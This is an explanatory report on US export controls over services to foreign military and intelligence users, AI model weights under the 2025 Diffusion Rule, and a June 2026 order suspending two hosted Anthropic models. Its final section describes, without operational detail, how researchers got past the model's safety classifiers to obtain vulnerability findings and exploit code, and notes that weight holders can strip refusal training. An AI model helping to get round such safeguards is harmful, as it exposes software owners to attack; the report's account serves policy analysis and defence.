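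Section 744.21 of the EAR, *Restrictions on certain 'military end uses' or 'military end users'*, covers Belarus, Burma, Cambodia, China, Nicaragua, Russia and Venezuela. For Russia and Belarus, an exporter needs a license for any item subject to the EAR if it knows that the item is for a military use or user. For the other five countries, the requirement covers only listed items.

A military end user can be an army, the national police, a government intelligence agency, or any company whose work is intended to support military end uses. A military end use means building an item into military equipment, or using it to help develop, produce, operate or repair such equipment. A Chinese truck maker with an army contract can qualify as a military end user even if most of its customers are civilians. BIS publishes a list of military end users, but the list is incomplete, so exporters also have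 to investigate unlisted buyers.

In 2018, Congress directed the president to control Americans' activities relating to foreign military intelligence services. BIS's *Expansion of Certain End-Use and End-User Controls* (2021) implemented this directive, effective March 16, 2021. The rule added military intelligence to section 744.6. It also created section 744.22, which covers all items subject to the EAR, because BIS thought restricting Americans' help would achieve little if companies could still ship goods to the same agencies.

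BIS's *Restrictions on exports, reexports, and transfers (in-country) to certain military-intelligence end uses* applies to Belarus, Burma, Cambodia, China, Russia and Venezuela, and to countries under the strictest US embargoes. It defines a military-intelligence end user as an intelligence or reconnaissance organization of the armed services or national guard. Its examples include Russia's GRU and the Intelligence Bureau of China's Joint Staff Department. BIS reviews license applications with a presumption of denial. In June 2026, BIS used the rule against an AI company.

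The 2021 rule also widened section 744.6 for weapons programs. Before then, a general service needed a license only if the US person knew that it would "directly assist" a program, the wording BIS had cited in its 2009 letter on cloud computing. The rule changed this wording to "support". BIS also stopped relying on the six-part definition of "use" that had confused laboratories. The revised section instead lists each activity separately, because someone who only repaired missiles could have argued under the old definition that he was not supporting their use.

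The control on Americans' work is still much narrower than the control on exports. Section 744.6 does not stop an American from servicing foreign-made computers for an ordinary Chinese army unit. Its military-intelligence provision also does not cover China's Ministry of State Security, a civilian agency, although the ministry's work may harm the United States more than that of many military units.

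### Americans in Chinese chip plants

In October 2022 BIS used section 744.6 in a new way, informing all US persons at once that they needed a license to help certain Chinese plants develop or produce advanced chips. The section lets BIS inform US persons that an activity needs a license because it could involve support for weapons. BIS normally tells one company at a time, in an is-informed letter, but it may also publish a notice. BIS reasoned that advanced chips could go into supercomputers, which could help design weapons.

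The rule covered shipping, arranging to ship, and servicing foreign equipment that was not subject to the EAR. An American employee of a Dutch or Japanese supplier could therefore need a license for work that the employer was free to give a Dutch or Japanese colleague. For some kinds of equipment, the American needed a license even without knowing whether the customer's plant made advanced chips.

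Suppliers reacted within days. ASML, the Dutch company that dominates the market for advanced lithography machines, told its American employees to stop serving customers in China. KLA and Lam Research, two American toolmakers, pulled back staff who worked at Chinese plants, and Yangtze Memory, a Chinese chipmaker, asked Americans in important technical jobs to leave. *The Wall Street Journal* counted at least 43 American citizens in senior positions at 16 listed Chinese chip companies. Many had been born in China and built careers in Silicon Valley before returning.

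BIS issued guidance later that month that narrowed the rule. The current text requires licenses for people who authorize a delivery, carry it out or service the equipment, but not for those who only do the paperwork. It also does not cover published information or the results of fundamental research. In October 2023 BIS exempted individual Americans who work for companies based in the United States or in certain allied countries, unless the company has a Chinese majority owner. By then Japan and the Netherlands had imposed their own controls on chipmaking equipment, so BIS had less need to restrict their companies through American staff.

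The rule now matters mainly for Americans who work for Chinese companies. They can apply for a license, resign, or give up their citizenship, which ends the restriction if they live abroad. Gerald Yin, the founder of the Chinese toolmaker AMEC, had been a US citizen, but the company's 2024 annual report listed him as Chinese.

The departures show that the rule changed behavior quickly, even among people whom BIS later exempted. They don't show how much the rule slowed Chinese chipmaking, because the controls on equipment took effect at the same time. Huawei still sold a phone with an advanced chip made in China in 2023.

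### The 2024 proposals

In December 2022 Congress extended BIS's authority over US persons' support from foreign military intelligence services to all foreign military, security and intelligence services. On July 29, 2024, BIS published proposals to use the wider authority, and the State Department proposed closing the gap in the definition of defense services.

BIS proposed to extend section 744.21 to all items subject to the EAR and to every country under a US arms embargo, plus Macau. US persons would also have needed a license to support those countries' armed forces, including mercenaries and paramilitary groups, or to help with military production. Repairing an army's ordinary equipment could have required a license, as could helping an electronics company develop chips that the armed forces had ordered.

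BIS proposed to cover civilian intelligence agencies in 45 countries and private companies that work for them. The list included China and Russia, and also American partners such as Egypt, Kuwait, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates. Thompson Hine's *Commerce and State Departments Issue Proposed Rules* (2024) describes a second BIS proposal covering foreign security services such as the police.

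The State Department's proposal, set out in the Federal Register, would have controlled paid assistance by US persons that "creates, supports, or improves" the intelligence activities of any foreign government, including by analyzing information. It also covered help with organizing, planning or training foreign military forces. Covington's *U.S. Departments of Commerce and State Issue Proposed Rules* (2024) explains that neither control would have required a connection to a defense article.

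The State Department planned exceptions for translation, medical and legal services, for training in general scientific principles, and for information technology that any business might use, including cloud services. BIS planned to require licenses for some of the services State would exempt. Under these plans, an American company could have run an email system for a Saudi intelligence agency without State's approval, but it would have needed a license from BIS.

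ArentFox Schiff's *Does the Proposed New ITAR Definition of 'Defense Services' Catch More*, a law firm commentary, asked whether the intelligence provision would restrict more activities than it freed from control. It noted that even close allies such as Canada, Australia and Britain have only narrow exemptions from the defense services rules. A retired analyst paid to assess satellite photographs for the German government might have needed approval. The State Department expected few applications, reasoning that people usually provide such services along with others that already need a license.

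The State Department also had doubts about using payment as the test. It did not want to regulate hobbyists who comment online on satellite images of the war in Ukraine. But payment could include gifts, lodging or political favors, and an unpaid volunteer might give a hostile agency more valuable help than a paid lecturer. The department asked whether another test would work better, such as whether the foreign government had requested the help.

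In September 2024 the State Department's *Revisions to Definition and Controls Related to Defense Services* (2024) extended the public comment period. *Trump Administration Publishes List of Planned ITAR Changes* (Stagg, 2025) reported that State had received at least 27 comments and still planned a final rule, after earlier attempts in 2011, 2013 and 2015. Neither department has finished its rule, and the definition of a defense service had not changed by June 2026.

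BIS had aimed to act in August 2025, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Exports, Trade Remedy Proceedings Among Rules on DOC Docket*. The firm's *Tariffs, Trade Remedies, Export Controls Among Rules on DOC Docket* shows that the Commerce Department's 2026 agenda still listed the measure as a proposed rule, so BIS may ask for comments again before finalizing it. BIS's November 2026 rule, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors*, amends the same part of the EAR, but its summary mentions no change to the control on Americans' support.

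### Hackers in the Emirates

The best-known case involving intelligence services arose in the United Arab Emirates. Marc Baier, Ryan Adams and Daniel Gericke, who had worked for US intelligence agencies or the military, later worked for an American contractor that provided cyber services to the Emirati government under a State Department agreement. The agreement barred the contractor from targeting Americans and required it to get US government approval before releasing information about certain hacking methods.

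Around the beginning of 2016 the three men moved to an Emirati company, which press reports identified as DarkMatter, and kept doing similar work without the agreement. They helped build systems that could break into a phone without its owner clicking on anything. Their former employer had told its staff that such work was a defense service and needed a license.

The government charged the three with conspiring to violate the arms export laws and to commit computer hacking and fraud. In September 2021 they accepted a deferred prosecution agreement, under which prosecutors drop charges if the defendants meet certain conditions. They agreed to pay about $1.7 million in total, give up their security clearances and accept limits on future work.

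The warnings made it easier to prove that the men had broken the law willfully, as similar warnings had in John Reece Roth's case. But because of the agreement, no court decided how far the definition of a defense service extends to hacking. Section 744.6 would not have helped the prosecutors much, because its military-intelligence provision did not exist when the men did the work and has never covered the Emirates.

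The 2024 proposal would have covered Emirati intelligence agencies. Morgan Lewis' *BIS Upgrades UAE Export Control Status* (2026) reports that BIS has since moved the Emirates into Country Group A:5, which consists mostly of close allies. The proposal exempted that group, so if BIS adopted the same wording today, Americans would not need a BIS license to support Emirati intelligence.

Defense services would still require the State Department's approval. In 2022 Congress also barred some former intelligence employees from working for foreign governments within 30 months of leaving their jobs.

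### Pilots who trained Chinese crews

Australian police arrested Daniel Duggan, a former US Marine Corps pilot who became an Australian citizen, in October 2022 at the request of the United States. American prosecutors allege that between 2010 and 2012 he trained Chinese military pilots, including in how to land on aircraft carriers, through a flight school in South Africa. They charged him with providing defense services without a license and with related offenses. Duggan denies the charges. In December 2024 Australia's attorney general approved his extradition, which he challenged in court.

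The case shows why the State Department controls training separately from technical data. A pilot can teach a landing technique without handing over a document or revealing a secret. Prosecutors don't have to show that he did either, but they must show that the students were military, which is easier to dispute when the training is at a private school in a third country.

Britain faced the same problem on a larger scale. In October 2022 its defense ministry said up to 30 former British military pilots had gone to China to train Chinese forces. Ministers pointed to new national security legislation, which Parliament passed in 2023. It punishes people who disclose protected information to benefit a foreign power or who assist a foreign power's intelligence services. Those offenses apply more clearly to a pilot who reveals secret tactics than to one who teaches general flying skills.

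Australia chose a broader rule. A 2024 law requires some former defense staff to get permission before working for a foreign military or government, except those of exempt countries such as the United States, Britain, Canada and New Zealand. Other Australians need permission to give certain military training. The maximum penalty is 20 years in prison. The authorities can enforce the employment rule without finding out what a former pilot taught, but it also restricts people who would have taught nothing sensitive.

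BIS added the South African school to its Entity List in June 2023, saying that the school trained Chinese military pilots using Western sources. The listing made it harder for the school to get American equipment, but it did not require American instructors to get a license to work there, because the Entity List restricts items.

### The Trenchant executive

Peter Williams, an Australian, was general manager of Trenchant, a unit of the American defense company L3Harris that makes hacking tools for the US government and its close allies. Over about three years he stole at least eight components of these tools and sold them to a Russian broker, which advertised that its customers included the Russian government. The broker promised him millions of dollars in cryptocurrency, and his contracts included further payments for support after the sale.

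Williams pleaded guilty in October 2025 to two counts of stealing trade secrets, and in February 2026 a judge sentenced him to more than seven years in prison. Prosecutors put his employer's loss at $35 million.

Export law might have applied as well. Williams lived in Washington, and section 744.6 treats anyone in the United States as a US person, whatever their citizenship. If he knew that his support might benefit the GRU, he would have needed a license. But prosecutors would have had to prove what he knew about the broker's customers. The trade secret charges instead required proof that he took valuable secrets from his employer and intended to benefit someone else. Those charges suited the theft, but trade secret law would not cover an American who wrote hacking tools for the broker from scratch.

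### Adapting an AI model for a foreign military

Section 744.6 appears to require a license if an American company hosts an AI model on its own servers and the Intelligence Bureau of China's Joint Staff Department pays the company to adapt the model and keep it running. By training the model further on the bureau's documents, or running the finished model for the bureau, the company would be performing a contract that it knows may benefit a military-intelligence end user. BIS would review the license application under a presumption of denial. The license requirement would apply whether or not sending answers over the internet is an export.

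The outcome is different for an ordinary Chinese army unit that wants help planning its fuel deliveries. Section 744.6 doesn't cover support for regular forces unless the work involves weapons of mass destruction or missiles, and section 744.21 controls only exports of specified items. Under BIS's old cloud opinions, using a program on an American server did not count as exporting it. The State Department's rules might still apply, because planning fuel deliveries for an army could count as "military advice". It is untested whether a model's answers can count as advice furnished by the company.

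Under the State Department's rules, whether the company needs approval to help an allied customer depends on the task. If the German army hired the company to adapt a model to operate a missile launcher on the Munitions List, the company would be helping a foreign person use a defense article and would need approval. Adapting the same model to sort job applications probably would not require approval. A general-purpose assistant falls between these cases, since a soldier could use it for both and the company may not know in advance what its customer will ask.

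It is also difficult to establish that a company knew whom it was helping when the customer signed up online. An engineer who attends meetings with foreign officers knows whom she is helping, but a company that answers millions of automated requests may not, unless its monitoring produces a warning. It is unclear how many suspicious prompts would amount to knowledge under the EAR's broad definition, or whether a company must read its customers' prompts.

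A person's work can also be several steps removed from the military or intelligence user. An American engineer at a Chinese AI company, for example, might improve a commercial model that military intelligence later adopts. The phrase "may assist or benefit," read literally, could cover her if she knew such use was likely. In a May 2025 policy statement, BIS warned Americans about supporting the training of models for prohibited uses, but it did not say how close the connection had to be. BIS could try to remove the doubt as it did for chip plants, by informing all Americans that specified AI work needs a license. It would then have to decide how many employees of American and allied companies to exempt.

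It is less clear whether section 744.6 restricts US persons from helping foreign military intelligence services use open-weight models. The only exclusion for published information in the current text applies to the chip rule, not to support for military intelligence. In 2024, however, BIS said it had a longstanding policy of not restricting activities that relate to published items. An American hired to install a freely available model for the GRU could cite that policy in his defense, though BIS could answer that he was selling his labor, not the model. His defense would be weaker if he also trained the model on the GRU's own files, because the result would be a new, unpublished model. He would also have less of a defense under the State Department's rules, which can require a license for help that uses only public information.

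A company challenging such a requirement in court might argue that it was only supplying speech. *Edler* treated technical help for a foreign arms maker as conduct. That reasoning applies to engineers who adapt a model for a known customer, but less clearly to a model that gives the same answers to everyone.

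## The licensing rule for AI model weights, January 2025 to November 2026

A company that adapts an AI model for a foreign customer may need a license for the help it gives. In January 2025 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) also tried to control the finished model. Its *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), usually called the AI Diffusion Rule, restricted exports of advanced chips and put model weights on the Commerce Control List for the first time. The new entry, 4E091, covered the weights of the most powerful unpublished models and applied to every destination, including close allies. BIS never enforced it and removed it 22 months later.

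### Why BIS chose the weights

An AI model combines an architecture, which sets out the calculations, with weights, the numbers that training adjusts until the calculations give useful results. BIS reasoned that a rival could often find the architecture and supporting code in public documents or work them out, but would need thousands of advanced chips and several months to produce new weights. If the United States controlled both the chips and the weights, a rival with everything else would still have a program that produced nonsense. The law firm WilmerHale's *BIS Issues Long-Awaited Export Controls on AI* (2025) noted that the entry did not necessarily cover the architecture or other code.

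Developers train advanced models to refuse dangerous requests, such as help with chemical weapons, but someone who holds the weights can remove these safeguards more easily than someone who only sends prompts. A terrorist group that obtained them could also keep the model's full abilities indefinitely and give copies of the weights to anyone. BIS wanted to review even exports to friendly countries because thieves could steal weights there too.

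The rule placed no new restrictions on hosted models. Foreign customers could still use the most advanced American systems through an app or a programming interface while the weights stayed on the provider's servers. The entry controlled where the weights were stored and had almost no effect on who could use a model or for what.

### Counting to 10²⁶

The entry covered weights from models that took at least 10²⁶ (100 trillion trillion) mathematical operations to train. BIS used the amount of computation as a stand-in for ability because models with the same architecture generally perform better with more training. Developers also decide how much computation to use before they start training, so they would know by then whether the entry would apply. BIS thought a lower threshold would be useless because companies already stored weaker models around the world and foreign developers offered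 similar ones.

The rule included instructions for counting operations, with a very simple network as an example. If a single layer has N weights, processing one piece of data takes about 2N operations, and working backward to correct the weights takes another 4N. Training on D pieces of data therefore takes 6ND operations. By the same arithmetic, a model with a trillion weights would reach the threshold after training on about 17 trillion words or fragments of words. Developers had to count operations from later training, such as fine-tuning, but not from collecting the data.

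A model's total sometimes also had to include the operations used to train another model. This applied when more than 10 percent of its training operations used unpublished data from a single model. Suppose a laboratory used 2 × 10²⁶ operations to train one model, then used that model to write a fifth of the training data for a smaller one, which itself took only 10²⁵. If the laboratory kept the data and the larger model's weights private, the smaller model's total included the larger one's training, and the entry covered both. Without this rule, a company could have transferred much of a strong model's ability to a smaller one and exported the smaller one freely.

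### How an open model could free a closed one

The entry did not cover published weights. BIS knew of no open-weight model that had taken more than 10²⁶ operations to train, and judged that the benefits of open models outweighed the risks for now. Small research groups used them to study safety, and small companies built translation tools with them. WilmerHale pointed out that the exclusion depended on a model's license terms. A freely downloadable model whose license barred redistribution might not have counted as published.

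A company could also modify a published model and keep the result private. The modified version stayed outside the entry unless the extra training exceeded 2.5 × 10²⁵ operations or 25 percent of the total, whichever was higher. (The rule's introduction gave the first figure as 2 × 10²⁵.) If the published model had taken 3 × 10²⁶ operations to train, a company could have added 5 × 10²⁵ and exported the result without a license, but adding 1.5 × 10²⁶ would have required one.

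The entry also excluded closed models weaker than the best open one. BIS reasoned that nobody would have a reason to steal a closed model if a better one was free. To apply the exclusion, officials had to estimate how many training operations it would take to match the best open model using the most efficient published methods, and closed models trained with fewer operations were excluded.

Suppose an American company spends 3 × 10²⁶ operations training a closed model. In March, officials estimate that matching the best open model would take 8 × 10²⁵ operations, which is below the entry's ordinary threshold, so the company's weights are controlled. In June, a Chinese company publishes a much stronger model, and officials estimate that matching it would take 4 × 10²⁶. The American company can now send its weights to a customer in Brazil without a license under 4E091, although its own model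 has not changed. It could rely on guidance from BIS or on an opinion from the Energy Department and the AI Safety Institute, a government body that tested models. Otherwise, it could ask BIS for a ruling. Later improvements in training methods would not lower the 4 × 10²⁶ figure, so they would not end the company's exemption.

The test could give the wrong answer because it compared operations rather than ability. BIS believed that closed developers had secret methods that got more ability out of the same number of operations. The American company's model might therefore be better than the Chinese one and not need a license, while another company that used 5 × 10²⁶ operations to train a mediocre model would need one.

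The exclusion also let a Chinese laboratory loosen an American control by publishing a strong model. *The Open-Weight Paradox*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, criticized the exemptions for limiting the rule to a narrow class of models. BIS had intended the narrow scope because it expected foreign developers to keep producing strong models and thought that controls on anything behind the frontier would fail.

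### Sending weights abroad

BIS named 18 low-risk destinations, mostly close allies such as Britain, Germany, Japan and Taiwan. A new license exception let exporters send weights to companies based there or in the United States that stored the weights under specified security measures. These companies could also keep the weights in other countries, except Macau and countries under a US arms embargo, such as China. An American company could have put its weights in its own secure data center in Brazil, but it would have needed a license to give them to a Brazilian bank. BIS would have reviewed the application with a presumption of denial.

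Companies based in the United States or the 18 listed places did not need licenses to give their permanent regular employees access to the weights, so a Chinese engineer at an American laboratory could work with its most advanced weights. The security conditions applied to storage abroad, so the rule did more to prevent theft from foreign data centers than leaks from laboratories at home.

BIS also claimed authority over weights produced abroad on advanced chips that were subject to the EAR. It adapted a rule written for factories, treating the chips and servers as a "major component" of a plant and the weights as the plant's product. A company in Abu Dhabi that trained a sufficiently large model on such chips would have needed a license to send the weights to Egypt, even if no American had worked on the model. Training the model further on other chips would not have removed the requirement.

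As written, the rule would also have required a Chinese company to get a license before sharing such weights privately with another company in China. BIS had little means of enforcing this. If the company published the weights instead, it would have needed no license.

BIS had said in 2009 that a cloud provider was not normally the exporter of what its customers produced. But BIS warned in the new rule that a provider might still be helping to break the law if it trained a model covered by 4E091 for a company based outside the listed countries. For example, the provider might train the model in the United States and give the weights to the customer's American subsidiary, which could then email them to the parent company. BIS told providers to ask whether the customer planned to export the model and, if so, to apply for a license or tell the customer that it needed one. Foreign companies that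 bought chips under the new license exception had to promise not to rent them to companies based outside the listed countries for such training.

### An announcement instead of a repeal

Companies had until May 15, 2025, to start complying with most of the rule. On May 13 the Commerce Department announced that it would not enforce the rule, calling it "ill-conceived and counterproductive". The web version of the press release said the department had "announced" a rescission, and the PDF version said it had "initiated" one. The press release had no legal effect on the regulations, which stayed in force until the department issued another rule.

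Senator Elizabeth Warren asked GAO whether the department should have sent this decision to Congress. The Congressional Review Act requires agencies to submit new rules to Congress, which then has 60 days to reject them under special procedures. GAO's *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (May 12, 2026) concluded that the promise not to enforce was itself a rule and that the department should have submitted it. The planned rescission was not yet a rule, because the department had taken none of the steps needed to carry it out.

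The Commerce Department argued that it had only told the public how it would use its enforcement discretion. GAO had accepted similar arguments before, as when the Education Department suspended the usual penalties on student loan borrowers for a year but payments remained due and interest kept growing. Commerce, by contrast, had set the whole rule aside for everyone, which suspended its license requirements in practice. Companies that relied on the announcement were still legally subject to those requirements.

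The formal repeal took effect on November 19, 2026, as part of a rule on remote access to chips. In that rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) confirmed that it had never enforced the Diffusion Rule. Unpublished American weights remain subject to the EAR, and end-use and end-user controls can still apply to them. BIS had already used such controls in June 2026 against two hosted models that 4E091 would have left available to foreign users.

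### What a government can still control after publication

*Beyond the Binary* (2026), a report on open-weight models, explains that neither the developer nor a government can recall published weights, and that users can remove a model's safeguards by training it further. Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, agrees that developers lose control at publication but argues that export controls can still work, though only at the right chokepoints.

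Hardware is the clearest remaining chokepoint. Running a model requires chips, and an army serving thousands of users would need many of them. Chip controls could therefore limit how much a country uses an open model, but they would do less against a small group that needs only a few answers.

Section 744.6 of the EAR may require Americans to get a license before adapting an open model for a foreign military-intelligence agency.

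A government could also regulate companies that run open models for customers. Truth on the Market's *Open Models, Closed Minds* (2026) favors giving more attention to firms that provide access to models and dropping export controls that don't work. A host can monitor its customers and cut them off. But a customer with enough chips can download the same weights and run them itself, so regulating hosts works better against casual misuse than against a foreign state.

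The remaining option is to control publication itself, as BIS did with encryption software in 1996 and still does with some gun files. Developers would have to check who was downloading their weights. An article on the law and policy site Just Security argued that such checks would destroy open access and hurt American innovation while doing little about foreign risks.

The Trump administration initially opposed such controls. Michael Kratsios, a White House technology official, said in August 2025 that the United States should export the best open models rather than ban them (Export Compliance Daily, 2025). A year later, according to Tech Policy Press, some officials were suggesting export controls and other restrictions on Chinese open models. They wanted to retaliate for alleged "distillation", in which a developer trains its model on the answers of a rival's model.

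Export controls are poorly suited to that purpose because they cover what leaves American jurisdiction, and an American who downloads a Chinese model is importing it. Tech Policy Press opposed a ban but thought developers of open models should have to reduce foreseeable risks, as developers of closed models should. This duty would apply before publication, when the developer can still change the model.

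### The gap between open and closed models

When BIS wrote the Diffusion Rule, it judged that the best open-weight models were less powerful than the best closed ones, partly because their developers had used less computing power. The gap has since narrowed, and *Beyond the Binary* describes open-weight models as rapidly catching up with closed ones.

The strongest private systems may be further ahead than public comparisons suggest, because laboratories can keep models to themselves. Benchmark scores also may not measure how useful a model would be to a particular army or criminal.

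A foreign company that is refused an American model can download a Chinese one that may be nearly as good, which limits what the United States can achieve by controlling weights alone. The Diffusion Rule's chip limits aimed to keep computing clusters in many other countries about 12 months behind the largest ones, but companies in those countries could still download models that others had trained on bigger clusters. Under 4E091, a smaller gap between closed and open models would have shortened the period of control, because each closed model became exempt once open models had caught up.

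A short delay can still be useful. If a new model is unusually good at finding software flaws, even a few months would give companies time to fix many of them before attackers had an equally good model they could run privately. The case for delaying a general office assistant is weaker, because the customer loses little by using an older model and may not return to the supplier.

The main drawback of the controls is that customers switch to other suppliers. *Open-Weight Diplomacy* (Sharma, 2026) argues that China gives its weights away to sell the products and services around them, leaving foreign users dependent on Chinese suppliers. Another article in Just Security predicted that shutting down American open-weight development would probably not slow China and would spread Chinese models instead. Most governments, universities and start-ups cannot afford to build a leading model, so they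 will build on whichever open models they can get. Those models are closer substitutes than the ones available to most foreign buyers of encryption in the 1990s.

A commentary in Lawfare goes further and calls it a fallacy that denying rivals access to American models keeps the United States ahead. A narrow gap supports this argument for published models and their near equivalents. It is weaker evidence for a model whose developer has neither released the weights nor offered public access, because rivals have no equivalent to download.

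### Whether weights are speech

4E091 mostly avoided First Amendment problems because it exempted published weights. Requiring a license for a private transfer to a known foreign customer resembles the licensing of technical help in *Edler*, where the court treated the help as conduct. A rule that required permission to post weights would raise the question of whether weights are protected speech, as *Bernstein* and *Junger* did for source code. Courts have not yet settled whether even object code is speech.

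The argument for First Amendment protection starts with researchers' reasons for publishing weights, which are to let others examine a model, repeat its results and look for dangers. BIS cited such research as a reason for not controlling open models. Researchers could compare weights to a musical score, as the Sixth Circuit did with source code in *Junger*. They could also point out that BIS classified weights as "technology", a label that President Clinton's 1996 order deliberately did not apply to encryption software.

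The argument against First Amendment protection is that nobody writes the weights. Daniel Bernstein wrote his encryption code to express an idea, whereas a training program sets a model's billions of weights automatically. Most people who download weights want to run the model, and the dissenting judge in *Bernstein* made a similar point about encryption code. Under the test the Third Circuit applied to gun files in 2026, code is protected only when the use at issue communicates ideas. A laboratory that posted weights with a research paper might meet this test, but a company that supplied them to run a customer service program probably would not.

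Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, considers it unclear whether weights are speech but proposes that any licensing system for them include First Amendment protections. The 1990s encryption rules lacked fixed deadlines and prompt court review. A rule with both would be more likely to survive if judges later decided that weights are speech, and developers would benefit from quick decisions even if judges decided otherwise.

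Deadlines are harder to apply to weights than to films, the subject of the Supreme Court's 1965 decision on these safeguards. If a developer may publish once officials miss the deadline, nobody can undo the release. The Fifth Circuit kept the Liberator gun files offline during that lawsuit for this reason. If the developer must wait for the court instead, a delay of a few months could eliminate much of an open-weight model's value to its developer, because competitors would have released better models by then.

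## The June 2026 order against two hosted AI models

Under the AI Diffusion Rule, foreigners could have kept using American models that ran on the developer's servers. On June 12, 2026, the Commerce Department used other powers to stop them from using two such models, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. The order lasted 18 days. It was the first time the US government had used export controls to take a commercial AI product off the market, according to The Next Web's *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (2026).

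### From release to recall

Anthropic had released both products on June 9. They share one underlying model, which is unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to a small group of partners, who used it to defend computer systems. Fable 5 was for the general public. Its safeguards included classifiers, which are smaller AI systems that monitor conversations and block requests that look like preparation for a cyberattack.

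Researchers at Amazon then found a way around the safeguards. They got Fable 5 to identify several software flaws and write code showing how to exploit one of them. After the government learned of their report, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent Anthropic a letter, which arrived at 5:21 p.m. on Friday, June 12.

The order was an is-informed letter, which the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) uses to notify one company that a transaction now needs a license. BIS can send one without publishing a rule or asking for comments, and it takes effect immediately. According to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”*, BIS regularly uses these private letters to restrict sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to particular Chinese customers, often before it issues a public rule.

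Lutnick's letter required Anthropic to apply for an individual license before exporting or transferring either of two named models to any country or any foreign person, "wherever located", News Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026) reported. The order included deemed exports, so it also covered Anthropic's foreign employees in the United States. Anthropic was supposed to apply through BIS's usual online system, and the requirement would last until another letter changed it, according to Heal Security's *U.S. Commerce Dept Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic’s Claude Mythos 5*. Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties for violations.

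An individual license suits an exporter that knows its customer. Anthropic said it served hundreds of millions of people and had no reliable way to check their nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for everyone, including Americans. Its other models stayed available. Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body that had been testing the two models, lost access too.

On June 26 Lutnick let Anthropic resume providing Mythos 5 without a license to organizations listed in an annex to his letter, to their foreign employees and to Anthropic's own foreign employees, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026) reported that more than 100 institutions, all American, were approved. A Canadian who worked for one of them could therefore use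 Mythos 5, but a Canadian bank could not. Fable 5 stayed offline, and Lutnick could change the list of approved organizations at any time.

Lutnick withdrew the whole requirement on June 30. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reported that, in return, Anthropic agreed to look for and address security risks, work with the government on standards for releasing these and future models, and report malicious activity. Lutnick reserved the right to reimpose the requirement if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its commitments. Fable 5 returned on July 1.

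### How dangerous the bypass was

Both sides accepted that researchers had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards, but they disagreed about how much it mattered. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) compares the two accounts. David Sacks, formerly the White House's lead official on AI, said a trusted partner had shown that the bypass could make a cyber weapon work. He said the government turned to export controls only after Anthropic refused its request to fix the problem or withdraw the model. *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* (Lawrence, 2026) reports that a senior official blamed Anthropic's "recklessness" in responding to the concerns.

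Anthropic replied in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that it had seen only a narrow technique, which amounted to asking the model to read a body of code and fix its flaws. The company said the flaws found this way were minor and already known. It also argued that if a narrow bypass justified a recall, no developer could release a leading model, because every safeguard in the industry has similar weaknesses.

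Anthropic later gave the tasks in Amazon's report to other models. Several less capable ones, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, found the same flaws. Every model it tested could reproduce the one exploit, even the much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5. If Chinese military intelligence could get the same help from a Chinese model, denying it access to Fable 5 would have achieved little, at least for these tasks.

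The comparison has limits, because Anthropic ran it while trying to get its products back and covered only what Amazon had reported. The same technique might have worked on more dangerous requests. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are the same underlying model, so only the safeguards kept the public from using Mythos 5's full abilities, and officials had reason to treat even a small flaw in them as a warning. Anthropic expected that someone would eventually find a "universal" bypass, which would unlock a wide range of harmful abilities. But testers, including the US and British governments, had not found one in thousands of hours of testing before the release.

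Anthropic took about two weeks to train a classifier that blocked Amazon's technique in over 99 percent of cases, although it also blocked harmless coding requests more often. The government could therefore have dealt with this bypass by getting the company to fix it. It is unclear whether Anthropic would have fixed it as quickly without the order.

Outside experts mostly thought the government had overreacted. More than 80 cybersecurity executives and specialists asked it to lift the restrictions, according to Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). Christopher Padilla, who ran export administration at Commerce under President George W. Bush, welcomed the settlement but warned about "ad hoc, transactional policymaking", Paubox reported.

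Some observers suspected the order came from a grudge, because earlier in the year Anthropic had refused to let the military use its models for domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons, and the government had put the company on a national security blacklist. Rozenshtein noted reports that officials had no plans to restrict other companies' models with comparable hacking skills. Four House members from both parties asked Lutnick in a letter, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations to the “Claude Mythos 5”* (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026), whether Commerce had tested other models against the same standard and whether it had given Anthropic a chance to fix the problem first.

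Export controls suited the government's concern about Anthropic's partners better than its concern about the bypass. Semafor reported that officials thought Anthropic had given Mythos to partners too closely linked to China, reportedly including a South Korean telecommunications company. Officials can check a named partner, and the annex in the June 26 letter let them do so. A bypass is just as useful to an American criminal, whom a rule about foreigners does not cover.

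### The two legal grounds

Lutnick relied on two provisions, according to the law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). The first, 50 U.S.C. 4817(b)(1), comes from the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, the statute behind the Export Administration Regulations (EAR). Under it, the Commerce Department controls "emerging and foundational" technologies essential to national security and can impose interim controls by informing a person that an export needs a license. An export control expert told Reuters that the department had never used this power before.

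The statute, as published on FindLaw, limits the power to technology that the government has already identified under another part of the same section, which requires a process with a notice and comment period. The House members asked whether Commerce had completed that process and, if not, why it thought it could skip it. The statute describes interim controls as one way of controlling technology already identified, so urgency alone does not seem to remove the identification step, though Commerce could argue that interim controls exist for threats that cannot wait.

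The other provision was section 744.22(b) of the EAR. The general license requirement in that section depends on what the exporter knows, but paragraph (b) lets BIS impose a license requirement itself if it sees an unacceptable risk that someone will use an item for military intelligence in one of the listed countries or divert it to an agency there. This makes paragraph (b) suitable for threats that officials know about and the company does not.

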